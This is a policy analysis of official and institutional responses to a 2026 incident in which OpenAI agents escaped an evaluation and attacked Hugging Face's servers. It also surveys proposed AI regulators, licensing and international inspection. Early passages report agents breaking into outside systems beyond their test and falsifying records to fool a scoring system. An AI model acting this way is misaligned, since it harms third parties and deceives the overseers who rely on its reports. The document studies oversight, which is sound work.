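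A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI, not METR, for the terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted a law to require it after serious incidents if companies would not offer it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough inquiry requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data matters because the agents that built the July message board were trained while earlier agents were already using one.

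### Inquiries in the United States and Australia

The FTC has the clearest power to compel answers in the United States. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites an Axios report based on a person familiar with the inquiry. But the FTC's consumer protection mandate is an awkward fit, because the main victim in July was a company whose servers the agents had broken into.

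A Senate inquiry can question executives in public, but it cannot fine a company or order it to change a training run. Australia also held a hearing. Australian officials can examine the Medicare portal's records, but they need OpenAI's records to explain what the agents were trying to do there.

A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hacking laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says its models' actions were unintended. If a court accepts that defence, a company could escape liability under such a law because it had lost control of its agents.

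California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the attack injured no one. It could still qualify under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers, since METR found agents falsifying their records. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring system and had only minor success. If the law did apply and the reporting period began on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, so Californians may never learn whether the state received one.

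### The Commission's questions and their dates

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. When Virkkunen said in November that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, she was talking about the whole series of incidents, including those at other companies. She confirmed to ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports. But the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

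Accounts of the Commission's formal requests give different dates, mainly because there was more than one round. The AI Office sent the first round, its general questions, in August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the security questions went to about ten developers of the most advanced models. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Commission's inquiries to the summer's hacks. It reported that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

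This may not have been a new request. The topics Virkkunen listed in a speech that day were the same as in August. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that five days earlier she had described the first requests as going to leading developers around the world. But Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that in October the Commission asked both companies about the breaches.

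Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that on the previous Friday, 6 November, the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

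The detailed questions went out 116 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and 96 days after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. In the meantime, the Commission had called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control. The experts warned that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Euronews as relayed by Bot Mutiny.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no fine.

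### Whether the AI Act reaches an escaped test

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act clearly did not apply to the summer's incidents because it exempts research and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had entered service because it had escaped from a test.

A Commission official, also quoted by Euronews, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but thought the Hugging Face case fell within its exception for escapes that affect the EU market, because the company has customers in Europe. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison shows why someone should be responsible, but it helps less in deciding whether a law about products applies, since no one had put these agents on the market.

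The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI can argue that this limit does not apply because it meant its test to be isolated. The Commission could answer that the conditions became real once the agents reached a working company's servers.

Bloomberg's sources describe another argument, which does not depend on treating the escape as a product launch. On this view, the developer breached Article 55 by assessing risk poorly during internal research, and the attack is the evidence for it. This looks like the stronger argument if OpenAI or Anthropic was already selling the model in the EU, because a developer's duties apply for as long as its model is on sale.

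Two OpenAI models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype of comparable scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the prototype was the main driver of the attack. The company did not intend to release the prototype. An order to withdraw or recall such a model would be pointless, because no customer ever had it.

The Commission may also have to show that the failure continued after 2 August, when its power to fine began, because the attack ended on 13 July. The proceedings could last well into 2027, and Bloomberg expects them to increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

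### Whether the response shows the system working

The companies' defenders have a reasonable case. OpenAI named itself as the attacker within a day of finding out, published a report full of embarrassing details and gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Anthropic searched its own records for incidents and announced what it found. Both companies then paused some of their riskier work. Industries with good safety records also have accidents, and they improve by investigating them openly.

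This is good evidence of candour after discovery, especially in Anthropic's case. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating. The defence also has little bearing on the weeks before discovery, when a functioning system would have acted on the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Every useful step, from searching old logs to setting the dates METR could examine, required a company's consent, so a developer that had less money or was less scrupulous could have skipped them all.

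Oversight failed most clearly on speed, one of the six tests. OpenAI let the evaluations continue after its first alert, the Australian government waited 12 weeks, and the Commission took until November to send its detailed questions. Oversight also failed on access, at least until the FTC and the Commission began using their legal powers in the autumn, because outsiders knew only what the companies or victims chose to disclose.

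The companies had almost all the power to act during the attack. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but no public body could halt the evaluation, and the Commission's powers had not yet begun. Oversight did better on independence. METR published findings uncomfortable for OpenAI, but it worked under OpenAI's terms and never examined the staff's decisions.

The ability to measure is harder to judge. OpenAI and METR reconstructed the agents' behaviour in great detail, and OpenAI's monitoring detected signs of trouble before the attack. The weakness was in interpreting those signs early enough to stop the run.

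The EU's mandate remains unsettled. If the Commission opens proceedings and the courts accept Scannell's reading of the Act, the EU will be able to order the recall of a model on sale in Europe but will have no authority over a more capable one that breaks into a European company during a test.

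## New institutions: what is proposed and what exists

Britain has no regulator that could order a frontier model off the market or halt a dangerous test. In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards and asked for a new regulator to fill many of them. That autumn another parliamentary committee, an expert panel in California and a group of 20 governments also called for new institutions. Most of these institutions were still only proposals in December.

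### The ten gaps

The first gap the committee identified is that British law doesn't define which harms from frontier AI are unacceptable, or how much risk is too much. Ministers would have trouble setting such limits, because experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing.

Nobody has a statutory right of access to models, no independent party has to verify developers' safety claims, and developers don't have to produce safety evidence before releasing a model. James Drayson, who runs the small British AI company Locai Labs, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the result was "the Wild West", with each company choosing its own tests.

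Another three of the committee's findings concern stopping dangerous AI. It found no power to halt development or deployment, too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as published weights. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a power to halt AI that applied only from release would not have prevented it.

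The last three gaps are incident reporting (including near misses), redress for people who suffer harm, and protection for whistleblowers. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, gave an example of the redress problem in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). A language model gave a Norwegian man's correct name and home town but falsely claimed that he had murdered two of his children. He got little response from the company and took legal action. The Commons inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs heard that contracts and financial pressure can discourage whistleblowers from speaking up.

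### A regulator for frontier AI, or for all AI

The Commons committee wants a statutory regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could block releases, pause high-risk training and testing, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Developers would have to reassess a system after any material change in its capabilities, safeguards or use. This would help address the problem that an audit can be out of date the next day if a company loosens a filter.

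Under this plan, ministers would decide which risks to accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers might tell AISI less if they knew its findings could lead to a ban, so the plan would not work without the legal right of access. Parliament may need firmer rights too. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a meeting the committee had requested in July.

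The plan's biggest weakness is jurisdiction. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are American or Chinese. A British regulator could stop OpenAI from selling a model to British hospitals, but criminals abroad might still use it to attack them. The hospitals' security staff would then lack the same tool for defence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so powers over research would reach at least some frontier work, but its American parent could move that work. The regulator would therefore have more influence over sales in Britain than over training.

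The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, calls for a regulator with a much wider scope. The MPs and peers were concerned about software that flags workers for discipline without good cause, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and sexualised deepfakes. They objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often know less about the risks.

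The human rights committee's proposed body would be the central place to raise concerns about AI. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the body could set codes of practice and transparency requirements and impose sanctions. The proposed law would ban a few uses outright, such as subliminal techniques. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reports that Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

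Britain already has at least 13 regulators with remits relating to AI, so another could add to the confusion. Regulators told the same committee in February that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). They do need more money, but it would not extend their remits to areas they don't cover. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee in October 2025 that no regulator covered AI in recruitment, or in large parts of the public sector such as benefits and tax. Education regulators had no explicit responsibility for technology in schools.

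The human rights committee proposes a regulator suited to harms that people already suffer, while the Commons committee proposes one suited to dangers that may appear first in a laboratory. If ministers created one body for both, it would need a separate frontier team with its own budget, because complaints about recruitment software could easily take up the time of staff who should be examining a new model.

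The government had committed to neither. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline for responding to the human rights report passed without commitments.

### Licensing before release

Before a company can sell a new medicine in Britain, it must show the medicines regulator that the medicine is safe, effective and of good quality, and wait for the regulator's decision. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* compares this with AI, pointing out that society does not usually let drug companies decide privately whether they have tested their products enough.

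Licensing would provide the missing pre-release evidence and the power to stop a release. It would be especially useful for models with published weights, because recalling them later would not work. But a general-purpose model is harder to test than a medicine, because it has no single stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, that a trial can measure. METR could not settle on a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator might never approve a model if it demanded proof of safety, or might approve nearly every model if it accepted whatever tests were available.

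Supporters can answer with the safety case, a structured argument that a developer has controlled particular hazards. The developer of a model that can break into networks would have to explain why its access controls, monitoring and containment were sufficient, but not prove the model harmless in every use. Birtwistle recommended learning from industries that use safety cases, where regulators can also remove products from the market. The regulator would still have to judge whether the argument was good enough, but the company could no longer release the model while that was in dispute.

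The other objection is cost. OpenAI supports mandatory rules for the biggest developers, and TechRadar suspects some self-interest, since rich companies can absorb expensive testing more easily than their challengers. The threshold for a licence therefore matters. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a set of licences, including one for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, can do that. Such a data centre would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its owner would still have to track its hardware and check its customers' identities, which is a heavy burden for a university laboratory.

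### An accident investigator

After a plane crash in Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can examine the wreckage, obtain records and question witnesses. It investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame. The regulator and the courts handle punishment separately, so pilots and engineers have more reason to speak frankly.

An equivalent for AI would have filled the largest gap in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR learned a great deal about the agents but could not investigate why OpenAI's staff had let the evaluations continue. A statutory investigator could have questioned those staff, copied the logs before anyone deleted them, and decided for itself which dates to examine.

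AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents have done, whereas a plane crash is hard to miss. An investigator would therefore have little to do unless developers also had to monitor their systems and report incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses are particularly valuable. On 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. An investigator might not have finished a report in that time, but it could have urgently warned OpenAI and other developers running similar tests.

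Investigations that avoid blame could also let a careless company off lightly. In aviation, other bodies guard against this because they can ground aircraft or bring prosecutions. A body that only investigated AI accidents would explain them well but have no power to prevent the next one, so it would work best alongside a regulator.

### Private regulators with public licences

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, test systems and enforce compliance. The government would oversee the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

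The proposal for private regulators mainly addresses verification and speed. A private regulator could replace an obsolete hacking test in weeks, without waiting for Parliament or a standards committee. It could also pay specialists salaries that public bodies usually can't match.

But the government needs a way to tell whether a private regulator is doing its job. For self-driving cars, it could count injuries per million miles and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly. It cannot count catastrophes from frontier models in the same way, because there may be none for years and then one that nobody can undo. Until then, lenient and strict regulators could have identical records. Officials could instead repeat a sample of each regulator's tests, but they would need public testers about as good as the private ones. Private regulators would then add to AISI's work but could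 not replace it.

California has adopted part of the idea. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and ordered agencies to speed up its implementation, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). His expert panel, which included Hadfield, wanted the state to set the baseline standards and have powers to limit the use of AI to design new AI. According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. This is somewhat stricter than the original proposal, especially if officials also assigned the auditors.

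### Scientific panels and joint laboratories

The least demanding kind of international institution is a scientific panel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, created in 1988, reviews published research and gives governments a common account of the evidence. A similar body for AI could help governments set limits, but it would have no right to see an unreleased model. It might also be slow, since Bengio's team had already concluded that one report a year was not enough.

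A joint laboratory would give governments more direct knowledge. The usual template is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries share equipment that few could afford alone. An AI version could build models for public use and develop safety methods that every company could adopt. It would also give public researchers experience training frontier models, which AISI lacks.

If the laboratory trained its own frontier models, it would become another competitor, and every member government might expect access to models that could be dangerous. It could avoid this by working only on safety, but then it might lack the most advanced models to study. Recruitment would be a problem in either case, because its researchers would probably come from AISI or the developers' safety teams.

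Canada has taken a smaller step by investing $150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory. Its research director, Iulian Serban, told the human rights committee that LawZero's first product would be a guardrail that companies could add to existing models. LawZero was just starting at the time, and no group of governments runs it. The guardrail would also do little about companies that chose not to install it.

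### Inspecting AI like nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare their material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

The analogy holds best for the physical side of AI. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, much as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly an H100's rate in training, a developer would need about 32,000 chips to complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. Inspectors could find a building that holds that many chips and count them.

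Regulators could also monitor the chips themselves. *The AI regulator's toolbox* describes research on "chip odometers" that would record how much a chip had been used and switch it off after a certain amount. Designers could add privacy protections so that a regulator never saw the user's code. This would make inspection more acceptable to companies but limit what an inspector could learn, since a high reading could come from training a dangerous model or from forecasting the weather.

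The analogy fails in other ways. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and that quantity barely changes. But the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls as methods improve, so inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and visiting more sites. Stolen plutonium also leaves a shortfall in the accounts, whereas someone can copy a model's weights without removing anything.

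The politics of nuclear inspection may be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and faced far lighter checks. AI inspectors would mainly have to visit the United States and China, the two powers with the most to lose from outside scrutiny. Even with a treaty, inspectors can miss a great deal. Iraq hid a weapons programme in the 1980s while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared sites, and governments only agreed on stronger inspection powers in 1997.

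An AI inspectorate could still verify a narrow agreement, for example that neither country would start a training run above an agreed size without notice. It would be much less useful for checking how agents behave in a test.

### What exists by December 2026

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members serving in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over American objections. The panel summarises evidence once a year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

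Government testing institutes have had a network since November 2024. Its members, which include Britain, the United States, the EU and Japan, compare methods and run joint tests. *Assuring AI in 2025* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the institutes' activities and recommended how they should validate generative AI. Shared methods are useful, but the network cannot make a developer submit a model, and its members have very unequal resources. The American institute gets about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

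On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both involve the two countries that matter most. If an AI agent from one country got into a power company's systems in the other, a quick call could prevent officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither country gained the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

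On 4 October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Trump can use the group to coordinate federal agencies, but it would probably need new legislation to order a company to withdraw a model. Its director also works for Trump, who has dismissed the need for guardrails.

The most ambitious body under discussion is Canada's "technology stability board". Twenty governments, including those of Canada, Germany and South Africa, asked UN members on 22 September to explore an institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" the same day. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted the board to evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board is modelled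 on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations but does not inspect individual banks, so Solomon's version would need considerably stronger powers. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that on 3 December he called the need more urgent but would not confirm that anyone would create the board.

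| Body or process | What it can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess published evidence | Appointed in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring governments and others together | Annual meetings planned for 2026 and 2027 |
| Network of testing institutes | Compare methods and run joint tests | Operating since November 2024 |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views and information about incidents | Announced in September 2026 |
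| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate American policy | Head named in October 2026 |
| Technology stability board | Would evaluate models before release | Proposed |
| Geneva AI Summit | Bring governments and companies together | Planned for 2027 |
| Manchester Compact | Would commit G20 members to common safeguards | Britain hopes for agreement in November 2027 |

None of these can compel a developer to do anything. The bodies that can, such as the European Commission and the FTC, get their powers from the law of a single jurisdiction. Forums can still lead to law, and a shared definition of an incident would make national reporting rules much easier to combine. But the summits at Bletchley Park, in Paris and in India, which the Geneva summit will follow, produced mostly voluntary commitments.

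Britain hopes to secure AI safeguards through the G20, a group of the largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. Burnham wants the group to agree on four guardrails: people should keep control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should benefit the public. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the group's meeting in Miami. The Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

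Ministers plan to seek this agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If they wait for the summit, a bill is unlikely to become law before 2028. The Commons committee warned against letting international talks delay safeguards at home, and asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives and milestones within three months. The committee has the better argument, because most of its proposals do not depend on another country. Britain could require incident reports and protect whistleblowers now, which would give it a working example to show the other members in Manchester.

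### Whether existing bodies would act sooner

Many people who want stronger oversight oppose a new regulator. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He feared a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament still discussing the legislation seven years later.

The EU's experience gives this argument some support. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. One of several advisory bodies the Act created was still electing its first co-chairs and adopting rules of procedure at its second meeting in November 2026, according to Uuk. An existing body already has staff, offices and legal powers. Canada's banking regulator, for example, was considering minimum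 standards for banks' use of frontier models and agents by October 2026, Chouiekh (2026) reported in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*.

A new regulator could also fall under the industry's influence, because it would oversee only a few companies, and most people who understood the models would have worked for those companies or hope to. A large regulator that supervises many industries depends less on any one of them.

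But existing British bodies have made little use of their head start. The financial regulators had clear powers in their own field, but Parliament's Treasury Committee found that their "wait and see" approach risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*. The MPs wanted stress tests for market shocks caused by AI. CoinGeek's *UK AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems* reports that they also wanted guidance on who in a firm should answer for harm that its AI causes.

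Britain has tried relying on existing regulators before. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister, concluded that the country did not need a new AI regulator. But it expected every regulator to adapt, and it supported plans to put the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) on a statutory footing, as ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported. The committee's conclusion depended on that reform, but ministers never gave the CDEI statutory status and later let its advisory board lapse.

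More money for existing regulators would not solve the main problem with frontier models, which is that none of these regulators has authority over the model itself. The Tony Blair Institute mentions a compromise in which a minister would hold interim powers until Parliament decided on a new regulator. A short law could give AISI a right of access, require incident reports, and let a minister suspend a dangerous release or test for a limited period. Independence would be weak, because ministers also want AI to produce growth, so the powers should expire on a fixed date. This arrangement would still be much quicker to set up than a new regulator.

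In the United States the obstacle is the presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and shutdown powers might attract large majorities from both parties. With at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, but only four Republican senators to break a filibuster. A narrow bill that Trump was willing to sign is therefore more likely than a new federal regulator.

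| Missing function | Gaps the Commons committee found | Proposals that would help | What Britain had in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | Ministers set limits using AISI's evidence, and the G20 agrees common safeguards | Developers' own thresholds |
| Access | Statutory powers to see models | A legal right of access for AISI or a regulator | Access by consent |
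| Verification | Independent checks and safety evidence before release | Licensing, licensed private regulators, or a technology stability board | Voluntary testing |
| Stopping development or release | Powers to halt, controls on training and internal use, and safeguards for irreversible release | The Commons committee's regulator, licensing, or interim powers for a minister | Developers' own decisions |
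| Incident reporting | Mandatory reports of incidents and near misses | A reporting law and an accident investigator | No general duty for frontier developers |
| Redress | Liability and routes to a remedy | Clearer liability, and the human rights committee's regulator as a point of contact | Courts and regulators with partial remits |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Safe channels for staff | A regulator that can receive reports, and protection for contractors and former employees | General employment law |
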